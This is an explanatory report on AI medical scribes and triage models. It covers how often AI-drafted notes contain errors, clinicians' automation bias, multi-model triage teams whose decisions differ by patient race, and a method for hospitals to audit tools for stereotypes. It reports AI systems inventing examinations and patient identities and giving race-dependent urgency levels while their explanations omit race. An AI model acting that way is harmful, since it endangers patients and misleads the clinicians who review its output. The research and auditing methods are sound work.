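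Tests of complete scribes have had mixed results. In the simulations reported in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, a patient's accent did not significantly change the total number of errors in the notes. The software recognised speech affected by a cleft palate almost perfectly but did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a speaker has trouble with a language's sound patterns.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers on five standard cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the scribes' notes had lower quality scores. According to TechTarget, the scribes were less consistent than people when the recordings had background noise, face masks or non-native English speakers. But in the two cases with accented speech, the difference between scribes and humans was not statistically significant. The cases differed in medical content, so the effect of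 an accent cannot be separated from the effect of the content.

AI scribes may reproduce an interpreter's mistakes more often when the interpreter gets the patient's words wrong than when the interpreter gets the clinician's words wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes reproduced 8 and 10 of the 10 scripted mistakes in interpreting the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician. In one case, a patient said that he did not hear well, the interpreter left this out, and one scribe's note recorded "no other hearing problems". Sometimes a scribe recovered what the interpreter had missed, such as a child's wheezing, apparently from the original Spanish. The test had too few scripted mistakes to give precise rates, but the difference between patient and clinician was clear in this test.

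### How often drafts contain errors

Researchers need to know how often notes are wrong in general before they can judge whether one group gets worse notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations came from two research collections, one of them made up of British consultations between real clinicians and actors, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. Because none were live visits, the researchers could give the same consultation to all three products.

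An AI model searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models from different companies then examined each of these, with instructions to reject it if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. They confirmed 618 errors, counting some mistakes more than once. At least one confirmed error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

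Many of the errors could affect care. One note recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultations were by telephone. One product omitted the doctor's working diagnosis from the notes of 22 consultations.

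The scribes invented patients' identities in 34 consultations, and these errors were the most relevant to stereotyping. When a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes often filled in the missing detail. One note called a patient who gave his name as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman". Another gave the patient's name as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Such guesswork may also explain why some of Gordon's drafts had the wrong gender.

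A model that has to guess a patient's identity may rely on associations between sex and illness or occupation, like those that Ngo and colleagues measured. Fox and colleagues did not report whether the guesses followed such a pattern. The scribes in their study had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex. When invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

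The error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 of the possible errors and had one model judge them twice. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject whatever it reasonably could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Under the second instruction, 97% of the notes in the sample contained an error, compared with 28% under the full procedure.

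Two clinicians who checked samples of the confirmed errors upheld 32 of 33. They also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, which suggests that the 31.3% figure is low by doctors' standards. Alternatively, clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged for them.

Figures from live clinics look better. Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, but considered 94.7% free of significant errors. The omission rate is close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found. Much of the remaining difference may come from what counts as a significant error, and doctors checking their own notes can miss errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patients'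 watchdog, also found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses in routine use.

### The missing comparison between patient groups

No published field study appears to have compared the wording of notes written by AI scribes across patients of different races, genders or social positions, so the evidence from working clinics cannot show whether the scribes describe some groups more harshly than others.

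The closest evidence comes from *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study of 12 general practitioners and 535 consultations. The doctors thought the summaries were less accurate when patients switched between languages, in phone calls, and in consultations with several people present. The researchers did not measure errors separately for patients who switched languages.

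In the study, notes written with the scribe contained 20% fewer symptoms and 18% more details of the treatment plan than before. The drop in recorded symptoms could matter most to patients whose accounts clinicians already tend to doubt, but the study did not test whether it was greater for any group.

A study of this size would be unlikely to detect a difference anyway. If 31% of one group's notes and 36% of another's contained an error, researchers would need roughly 1,400 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Irvine collection is far larger. Researchers could make a first comparison by linking its drafts to patients' recorded race, sex and language, without recording new visits.

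A raw difference would still need careful interpretation, because patients also differ in their illnesses, their doctors and what they say during the visit. Recordings would help most, because researchers could compare what patients said with the scribe's unedited drafts. If two patients both said they had stopped their tablets because of dizziness, but the drafts called one "noncompliant" and gave the other's reason, researchers could trace the difference to the scribe.

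## Experiments with clinicians, and why review of single notes misses bias

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct a model's errors. A doctor reads and signs an AI scribe's draft, and a triage nurse can overrule a suggested urgency level. This safeguard works against stereotyped output only if clinicians notice the stereotype and can keep it from influencing them. Researchers have tested this with human-written notes and with advice from biased software.

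### Trainees who read a stigmatizing note

The best-known experiment used an invented patient, Mr R, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who comes to an emergency department in severe pain. The researchers randomly gave each of 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) one of two notes about him. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but one also had about 20 stigmatizing words and details that the researchers had collected from real records. The sickle cell note that Huang and colleagues later gave to language models contained several of the same phrases, such as "narcotic dependent".

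The trainees rated their attitude to Mr R on a scale from 7 to 35. The average was 20.3 with the stigmatizing note and 25.1 with the neutral one, according to *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (Goddu and colleagues, 2018), which replaces the figures in the original abstract. The residents also chose his painkillers, and the researchers scored the intensity of treatment from 2 to 7. This score averaged 4.7 with the stigmatizing note and 5.3 with the neutral one.

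The trainees then judged how the note's author felt about Mr R. Of those who had read the stigmatizing note, 45% thought the author's attitude was neutral or positive. Many of the others could point to the loaded phrases when asked, but by then they had already made their judgments. A reader may therefore recognise such language and still be influenced by it, although the study did not check whether trainees who noticed the wording treated Mr R differently from those who missed it.

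Residents had more negative attitudes than students whichever note they read, so hospital experience did not seem to help. The effect in ordinary practice is probably smaller, because few real notes contain 20 such phrases. All the trainees came from one medical center and chose from fixed answers.

### Advice from deliberately biased systems

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people follow biased advice. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries each of calls to an invented crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, whose race and religion the researchers varied at random. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

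Some participants decided alone. Others received advice from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The training took only 2,000 short example sentences. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. Two further groups received the same kinds of advice from an unbiased version of the model. The table gives clinicians' odds of calling the police.

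| Advice the clinicians had | Black men compared with White men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Only the odds ratios for the biased recommendation differed significantly from 1. Clinicians who showed no bias without the software's recommendations made biased decisions when they received biased ones. Their training seems to have helped little, since the other participants responded in much the same way. Adam and colleagues caution that the summaries stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more careful. A less direct cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed an existing bias.

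Adam and colleagues recommend flags over instructions. The wording clearly changed how far clinicians followed the biased model: a recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would do so, while a flag had no detectable effect. The evidence that flags also reduce racial bias is weaker, because a difference as large as 1.54 versus 1.12 could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The evidence is stronger for religious bias. The flags may also have been harmless mainly because clinicians ignored them. The biased model raised more flags than the unbiased one, and the researchers suggest that clinicians found so many police calls unreasonable. Clinicians might not notice a subtler bias.

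Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians spot a model's faulty reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with software that reads chest X-rays, not a language model, in a study that ran from April 2022 to January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. Without help, they were accurate about 73% of the time. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if a heat map also showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

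Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heat maps did not help clinicians recover that accuracy, even when the maps highlighted bones instead of lungs. This is a worse result for clinician review than the police experiment, because the fault was visible in a single case.

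### Automation bias with language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes two forms from older research on aviation and monitoring: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. A doctor using an AI scribe might sign a draft that omits a symptom or records one the patient never had.

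Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review adds that fluent text might make automation bias worse, but the studies it found had not tested this directly.

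Trials with language models suggest that doctors are more selective than the radiologists were. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the model's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

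Doctors gave way to the model much more often when they thought that a citation supported it. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought that none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged the citations, so some may have rated a source generously because the answer had already persuaded them.

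In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to make doctors more careful with advice from a language model. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. To help them judge when to doubt the advice, one group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which summarised ratings from three other models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

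Doctors may depend on a model less in everyday care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which software could not reliably tell notes written with a chatbot's help from notes written without it. The paper takes this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong suggestion.

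Only one of these trials varied the patient's identity. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman from the same script. After advice from GPT-4, the physicians' average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The advice did not depend on the patient's race or gender, so although the doctors accepted good advice about both patients, we don't know whether they would have resisted biased advice. Testing this would require repeating the police experiment with a current model whose advice differs between groups as subtly as the audits suggest.

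### A reviewer sees one version of the patient

Better-trained or more sceptical clinicians would still struggle to detect bias in a single note, however closely they read it. In a counterfactual pair, bias is the difference between the model's decision about a patient and its decision about the same patient with another identity, and the clinician sees only the first decision. Emily Alsentzer, who worked on the GPT-4 study by Zack and colleagues, told Brigham and Women's Hospital that it is "very challenging for clinicians to detect systemic biases" from individual cases.

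Suppose a model triages 1,000 patients, and 80 of its decisions (8%) would change if the patient's race were different, beyond what random variation would explain. Most of these changes will be between neighbouring urgency levels, such as 2 and 3, where two careful nurses could also disagree. A nurse who overrules only unreasonable decisions may therefore overrule none of the 80.

To see a pattern over time, she would have to keep count across thousands of patients. If 60 of the 80 changes make the Black version of the patient more urgent and 20 make the White version more urgent, the net difference is 4 patients in every 100. If about half of all patients receive an urgent level, she would need roughly 2,450 Black and 2,450 White patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 20 patients a day, that would take about 245 working days. Even then, she could not be sure that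 the model was responsible, because real patients also differ in how ill they are.

An auditor who has both versions of each case needs far fewer cases. If 60 of 1,000 pairs differ in one direction and 20 differ in the other, McNemar's test gives (60 − 20)² ÷ 80 = 20, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

Bias is hardest to see in a single note when the decision is a matter of judgment and several answers are acceptable, as in much of medicine. If a model recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic, one note is enough to show the mistake, whatever caused it.

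*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and saw possible bias in only four (1.1%). They judged whether each note included or left out anything that might raise the risk of unfair treatment for vulnerable patients. A physician can spot an insulting phrase this way, but someone who has only Mrs Smith's summary cannot know that the model would have mentioned the missing care package for Mr Smith. Because the 1.1% counts only bias visible in a single note, a hospital should not take it as a sign that the scribe treats groups equally.

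### Teams of models in emergency triage

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before making a recommendation, in the hope that the copies will correct one another. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this removes bias. They wrote five versions of each of 120 real emergency department cases from the Boston hospital that supplied the records for the MIMIC databases. The versions differed only in the patient's race, which was given as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or not stated.

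Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading those of other copies. A final step read all five answers and made the team's decision. The researchers tried four structures:

- In a shared pool, every copy read the other four.
- In a ring, each copy read its two neighbours.
- In a chain, each copy read only the one before it.
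- With a hub, one copy read all the others, and they read only the hub.

The five models were publicly downloadable versions of Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers tested each model with four structures and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

Before any discussion, changing the patient from White to Black altered the urgency level in 6.2% to 10.6% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes are probably random, because the researchers used a setting that varies a model's answers, but most made the Black patient's case more urgent. Phi-4, the most even of the five models, rated the Black version more urgent 63 times and the White version more urgent 26 times. For Llama, the counts were 99 and 11.

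After discussion, the teams' final decisions were still more urgent on average for Black patients in all 20 combinations. Decisions about tests, scans, admission and painkillers differed in the same direction in every model. Most combinations also gave Hispanic and Asian patients slightly more urgent levels than White patients. Each model had at least one structure in which the gap was at least as large as before the discussion, but that structure varied by model, so a hospital could not avoid the problem by choosing a particular design.

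The gaps were small, ranging from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level on the five-level triage scale. If every change was by one level, that is a net shift of about 2 to 7 patients in 100. The teams gave the Black and White versions the same level in at least 87% of pairs.

The count of 20 combinations also overstates the evidence, because every combination used the same 120 cases. Llama's shared-pool team, for example, gave the Black version the more urgent level 14 times and the White version never, but each case was run three times, so as few as five patients could account for all 14. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the direction of the gaps, because five models from different companies showed the same one. The exact size of each gap is much less certain, and the researchers present their figures as descriptive.

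An accuracy check would have missed the difference. For 60 of the cases, Wang and colleagues could compare the teams' levels with those in the hospital's records. The teams were wrong by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and this error differed by less than 0.05 between Black and White versions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in how much care the models assign, not in how competent they are. But so few decisions changed that the average error would differ little whether or not those changes were right.

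### Why late corrections failed and pooling worked

One case shows what happened inside a team. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure, and he had once survived a sudden cardiac arrest. Five copies of Qwen3 assigned these levels, where a lower number is more urgent:

| Stage | White version | Black version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 |
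| After one round of discussion | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Team's decision | 3 | 2 |

Two copies had given the Black man the same level as the White man, but they switched to the majority's answer after reading the other copies' answers. A doctor who read either record would see five opinions agreeing on a defensible level. The researchers use the term "disparity laundering" for when a team treats versions of a patient differently but its decision passes every check that looks at only one version.

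They tried two corrections at the final step: masking the patient's race in the text that this step read, and adding an instruction to ignore race and use only the clinical facts. Neither changed the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level in any combination, and in some the gap grew. The bias was already in the urgency levels that the final step read. If it reads five 2s for one version and five 3s for the other, it will return a 2 and a 3, whether or not the text includes the patient's race. The instruction to use only clinical facts does not help either, because a colleague's urgency level looks like a clinical fact.

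A reader could not have found the cause in the models' explanations either. In a further test, Qwen3 and Mistral gave reasons for every answer. Wang and colleagues examined 1,983 explanations from the cases in which the Black and White versions ended at different levels and found no mention of race.

Telling every copy from the start to set stereotypes aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The instruction may have drawn attention to race, though the researchers did not test this. Young and Matthews got a similar result when they told single models to ignore demographics.

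Masking did work when it removed the patient's race before any copy received it. The versions were then identical, so the gap had to be zero, and accuracy barely changed. Such masking is easy in an experiment where race is one word, but in a real file the rest of the text can still reveal it.

Wang and colleagues favour pooling several versions of the patient. One copy of the model reads the White version, another reads the Black version, and so on, and the copies then discuss the case. This lets the team compare versions, which a reviewer of a single note cannot do. With a shared pool of answers, the difference between the copies that read the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller by the last round than the gap in the ordinary team's decisions. The method failed when the copies worked in a chain, where no copy sees all the others' answers. In that arrangement, the gap persisted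 in two models and widened in three.

Those percentages measure how far the copies still disagree, whereas the figures for ordinary teams compare final decisions about two versions of a patient. The pooled team reads all the versions whatever the real patient's race, so its decision cannot depend on that race except through random variation. Averaging the decisions for the different versions without any discussion also gives a gap of zero. Agreement doesn't make a level correct either. In one case the copy that read the White version began at 4 and the copy that read the Black version began at 3, and all five copies settled on 3.

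Pooling could also help human reviewers. Software could run several versions of each case and tell the nurse when the recommended level changes with the patient's race, so she knows that the decision needs her own judgment. The software would have to run each version a few times, because random variation would otherwise cause many false warnings.

### What a reviewer can catch, and what would help

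Clinician review still removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also notes that omissions are harder to find than mistakes.

| Fault | Can a clinician find it in one note? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An invented fact, such as an examination that never took place | Yes, if the clinician remembers the visit | Time to read the draft soon after the visit |
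| A missing fact, such as the dizziness behind a stopped medicine | Sometimes | The transcript beside the draft |
| A loaded word, such as "claims" | Yes, but familiar words are easy to pass over | An alert on wording |
| Advice that changes with the patient's identity | Only if the advice is clearly wrong | Several versions of the same case |
| Vaguer or harsher notes for one group | No | An audit that pools many patients' notes |

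Physicians often miss even visible errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians in an experiment by Biro and colleagues missed an average of two-thirds of the erroneous AI-drafted replies to patients. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 15% of 960 drafts unchanged. Some of those drafts may have needed no correction, but the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which suggests that some checked much more closely than others.

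A transcript next to the draft would make checking easier, and people defer to a system more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. But the dermatology trial suggests that the transcript must be displayed carefully. Suppose a scribe writes "noncompliant with medication" about the man with the sore knee and links the phrase to his words "I stopped them". The link appears to support the draft, so a hurried doctor may not check the rest of the transcript. The display should include the rest of his sentence, "they made me dizzy", which explains why he stopped.

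Doctors also need time to review drafts. *For the record* reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, which comes to 90 minutes for 20 visits. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that AI-drafted replies can add editing work. A hospital that counts on a scribe to free time for extra appointments may leave too little time for review. It is less clear that time pressure itself makes people defer to software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes earlier findings as inconsistent.

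Alerts about stigmatizing wording would have to be selective. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatizing language in 42.8% to 59.1% of common types of hospital note. An alert using a definition that broad would appear on about half of all notes, and doctors would soon dismiss it unread. A short list of phrases such as "drug-seeking" and "poor historian" would interrupt them less but would miss subtler wording.

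Traffic-light ratings like those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues can warn of errors that other models detect, but they may miss a bias that the models share. All five models in *Disparity Laundering* showed bias in the same direction. If three such models rated a fourth one's advice, they could all approve a level that they would have changed for a patient of another race.

Hospitals therefore need audits that detect differences between groups by comparing versions of the same case or pooling the notes of many patients. The nurse in the example would take about a year to see 4,900 patients, but a hospital where 300 clinicians each see 20 patients a day would have 6,000 records after one day.

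## How to test a documentation tool for stereotypes

Suppose a hospital is about to buy a tool that drafts discharge summaries. A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines changed and what follow-up the patient needs. The doctor may read nothing else from the hospital, so may never learn a fact that the summary omits. The hospital first wants to know whether the tool treats some groups of patients differently. It can build a test from methods that researchers developed for other tasks.

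### Choosing groups and records

The hospital should first write down what the tool will do and who will rely on it, because these determine which differences in its output matter. A billing clerk can manage without knowing why a patient stopped a medicine, but a doctor who doesn't know may prescribe it again.

Race and sex are the obvious comparisons, but some studies of human-written notes found much more stigmatizing language about patients with sickle cell disease, addiction or no home. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) used 32 details that can stand in for a patient's background, each with a positive and a negative wording. Covering them all would require a very large test, so a hospital might choose four comparisons: Black and White patients, Hispanic and White patients, women and men, and patients with and without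 a home. The last comparison needs extra thought because a good discharge plan for a homeless man may differ from another patient's, but the description of his pain should not.

The test should use the hospital's own full-length records. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) had eight models predict whether intensive care patients would die, using either 1,001 real admission notes or short templates with only a few facts from each. Changing one vital sign, such as the heart rate, flipped the prediction in an average of 4.4% of cases with the full notes and 21.9% with the templates. A single detail has more influence when there is little else to read, so a test on short cases may exaggerate the effect of a patient's race. Short cases also can't show what the tool leaves out of a long file.

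### Several versions of one hospital stay

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, adapted paired testing from studies of bias in hiring. They used software to change the patient's sex in emergency notes. Models trained on real emergency department data then rated the same cases as less severe when the patient was described as female. A hospital can edit its own records in the same way, leaving out any that would no longer make medical sense, such as a record of a man's prostate surgery.

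A test case could be a man who stopped his blood pressure tablets because they made him dizzy and later went into hospital with chest pain. The tool would summarise several versions of his stay.

| Version | Change to the record | What the summary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Include the reason he stopped the tablets |
| Identity | "White man" becomes "Black man" | Keep the same facts and tone |
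| Harmless | Bed 14 becomes bed 12 | Keep the same facts and tone |
| Clinical | "They made him dizzy" becomes "they gave him a rash" | Give the new reason |

The harmless edit is a control that measures how much any small change to the text changes the output. If changing the bed number alters the summaries as often as changing the patient's race does, the test shows that the tool is unstable but provides no evidence of racial bias. The hospital should also run every version at least three times to measure random variation.

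The clinical edit tests whether the tool responds when it should. *DeVisE*, a study by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues, mainly shows why this test is needed. A tool that ignored most of the record could easily pass the identity test. One medical model in the study, Meditron3-Phi4, changed its prediction of death after only 0.6% of the edits to vital signs in full notes, but its predictions were right for only 41% of patients. Changing a patient's gender or ethnicity usually had a small average effect on the predicted length of stay, though flip rates reached 23%. The researchers report no results for a harmless edit, so some of those flips may reflect sensitivity to any change in the text.

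Someone has to check the edits. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used a file-comparison program to confirm that each edit changed only the intended detail, then reviewed the records by hand. They found and corrected errors in about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted. Clinicians, not language models, should write the clinical edits. *Beyond Accuracy* asked six models to make a different answer correct with the smallest realistic change to a case, and the models succeeded in only 228 of 900 attempts.

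### A test without these controls

*Beyond Accuracy* also shows that a test of patient identity is hard to interpret without a noise control. It added each of six descriptions, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", to the start of 150 medical exam questions and compared the six models' answers with their answers to the original questions. The answers differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

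But the software often inserted an age of 45 whatever the question said. One case described the patient as both a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman in the same sentence. If a model changes its answer after such an edit, the contradiction may be the cause rather than bias. The models' settings also allowed answers to vary between runs. The researchers had ten runs of each question on file but did not report how often the answers changed, so it is unknown how much of the 20.3% is noise. Even that total is uncertain, because the paper's rates for individual models average 36%.

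GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models under test, then judged whether the explanations contained stereotypes. It raised 3,128 flags, equal to 58% of the comparisons, and 1,932 of them were categorised as "Other". No clinician checked any of them. In the case of the 25-year-old woman with double vision, the judge flagged an explanation that named a tumour for the "white male" version, on the grounds that this could reflect a stereotype about men and serious disease. It seems to have treated a changed diagnosis as a sign of prejudice. The paper recommends using the flags to choose cases for clinicians to review, which is reasonable, but a hospital shouldn't read them as a count of stereotypes.

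### Comparing facts, wording and decisions

Before anyone runs the discharge tool, a clinician should list the facts that a safe summary of each record must contain. For the man with chest pain, these might be the test results, his new tablet, the dizziness caused by the old one and a blood test due in two weeks. The main result can then be whether the summary contains every fact on the list. A pair counts as changed if one version's summary is complete and the other's is not. If the hospital runs each version three times, it can use the majority result for each.

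To test wording, the hospital should compare each summary with its source record and separately count the stigmatizing phrases the tool copied and those it added. If "noncompliant" was already in the record, the hospital may need to correct the record. The tool is at fault if it changed "stopped because of dizziness" to "noncompliant".

To test the effect on decisions, the hospital can give the summaries to doctors with a fixed question, such as whether the patient needs an appointment within a week. Before doing so, it should replace "he", "she" and other identity words with neutral ones. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the content of the summaries, not from the doctors' reactions to the patient's race or sex.

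People should also read a sample of the summaries without knowing which group each patient belongs to. As a starting point, Pfohl and colleagues' *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) provides rating forms that cover several kinds of bias and EquityMedQA, a collection of questions designed to provoke biased answers. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public used the forms to rate answers from Google's medical models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2.

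The forms would need adapting because they concern answers to medical questions, not summaries of records. The questions are useful for discovering kinds of failure, but the researchers chose them to be difficult, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often a tool fails in ordinary use. The mix of raters is easiest for a hospital to copy. A doctor can tell that a summary omits a drug interaction, and a patient can better judge whether "poor historian" is insulting.

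Patients won't all agree on which phrases are acceptable. *From Context to Care* (Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter, 2025) points out that members of the same community may prefer different words for their shared identity. A hospital should keep the individual ratings and comments, because an average could hide a phrase that most patients accept and a few find humiliating.

### How many pairs

Suppose that 8% of pairs change when the patient's identity changes, and that twice as many changes go against one group as against the other. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this imbalance at the 5% significance level. If p is the share of changed pairs that go against the first group, here two-thirds, the number of changed pairs it needs is approximately:

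(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is 69 changed pairs. Since only 8% of pairs change, the hospital needs 69 ÷ 0.08, or about 860 pairs in all.

A test with 100 pairs would produce about eight changed pairs. All eight would have to change in the same direction for the result to be statistically significant, since even a seven-to-one split would not be. If the true ratio were two to one, the chance of that would be about 4%. A vendor's report of "no significant bias" from 100 pairs is therefore almost no evidence that the tool is unbiased.

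Noise increases the number of pairs the hospital needs. If random variation changes another 8% of pairs, split evenly between the groups, the overall split falls from 67:33 to about 58:42, and the hospital needs about 1,750 pairs. Repeated runs can reduce this number by removing some of the noise.

A milder imbalance also takes more pairs to detect. In Young and Matthews's triage audit, Gemini 3 Flash changed its decision in 11.7% of pairs, with 1.34 changes against women for each change against men. A test would need roughly 3,160 pairs to have the same 80% chance of detecting that imbalance.

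Each additional comparison brings another chance of a false alarm. With four independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about 19%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, but each comparison then needs more pairs.

| Comparisons | Significance level for each | Changed pairs needed for each | Total pairs needed for each |
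|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69 | 860 |
| 4 (four pairs of groups) | 1.25% | 98 | 1,225 |
| 12 (four pairs of groups, three results) | 0.42% | 121 | 1,510 |

The same records can be used for all four comparisons, because the tool can summarise several versions of each. If each of 1,225 records has seven versions (a baseline, four identity versions, a harmless edit and a clinical edit) and the tool summarises each version three times, it will write 25,725 summaries. This is feasible, since Rickman's study of care records used 29,616. Clinicians' time is harder to find, because listing the essential facts in 1,225 records would take about 100 hours at five minutes per record.

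The hospital can save effort by naming one main result in advance and treating the others as leads for further testing. It should be careful about merging groups to save effort. A tool might shorten summaries only for Black women, and comparing all Black patients with all White patients would dilute that effect.

### Setting the limits beforehand

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Otherwise managers who already want the tool will be tempted to explain away a bad result. "No significant difference" is a poor standard because a tool would pass most easily when the test is smallest. A better standard is to set the largest difference the hospital will accept and require the test to rule out anything bigger.

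For example, the hospital might allow a net difference of two incomplete summaries per 100 pairs and require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within that limit. If the tool has no bias and 8% of pairs change at random, the hospital needs about 2,100 pairs to have an 80% chance of the tool passing. Showing that a tool is acceptably fair can take more than twice as many pairs as detecting the two-to-one imbalance above.

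The limit of two percentage points is a judgment about harm and can't be derived from statistics alone. If the hospital treats 10,000 patients from the affected group each year, the limit would permit about 200 extra incomplete summaries. That may be tolerable if the missing fact is a normal scan result, but not if it is a follow-up appointment for suspected cancer. Some faults, such as repeatedly inventing drug misuse for one group, should fail the tool regardless of their frequency.

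A failed test doesn't always mean patients would be better off without the tool. The alternative is a summary by a tired doctor, who may also leave things out or write "noncompliant". The hospital can't test a doctor on thousands of paired records, but it can have reviewers check a sample of doctors' existing summaries against the same lists of essential facts.

### Detecting stigmatizing language automatically

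The hospital will probably want software to search for loaded phrases, because 25,000 summaries are too many for people to read. Published accuracy figures for such software vary widely. *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes* (Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 on emergency notes from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Three other studies tested smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

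| Study | Text | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* | 3,643 notes | Llama model with six examples | 70.2% |
| *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* | 5,043 sentences from discharge summaries | Gemma 2 with instructions only | 83.5% |
| Same study | Same | Llama 3 with 32 examples | 87.7% |
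| Same study | Same | RoBERTa trained on 3,543 sentences | 94.5% |
| Apakama and colleagues | 200 checked Mount Sinai notes | GPT-4 with instructions only | 90% |
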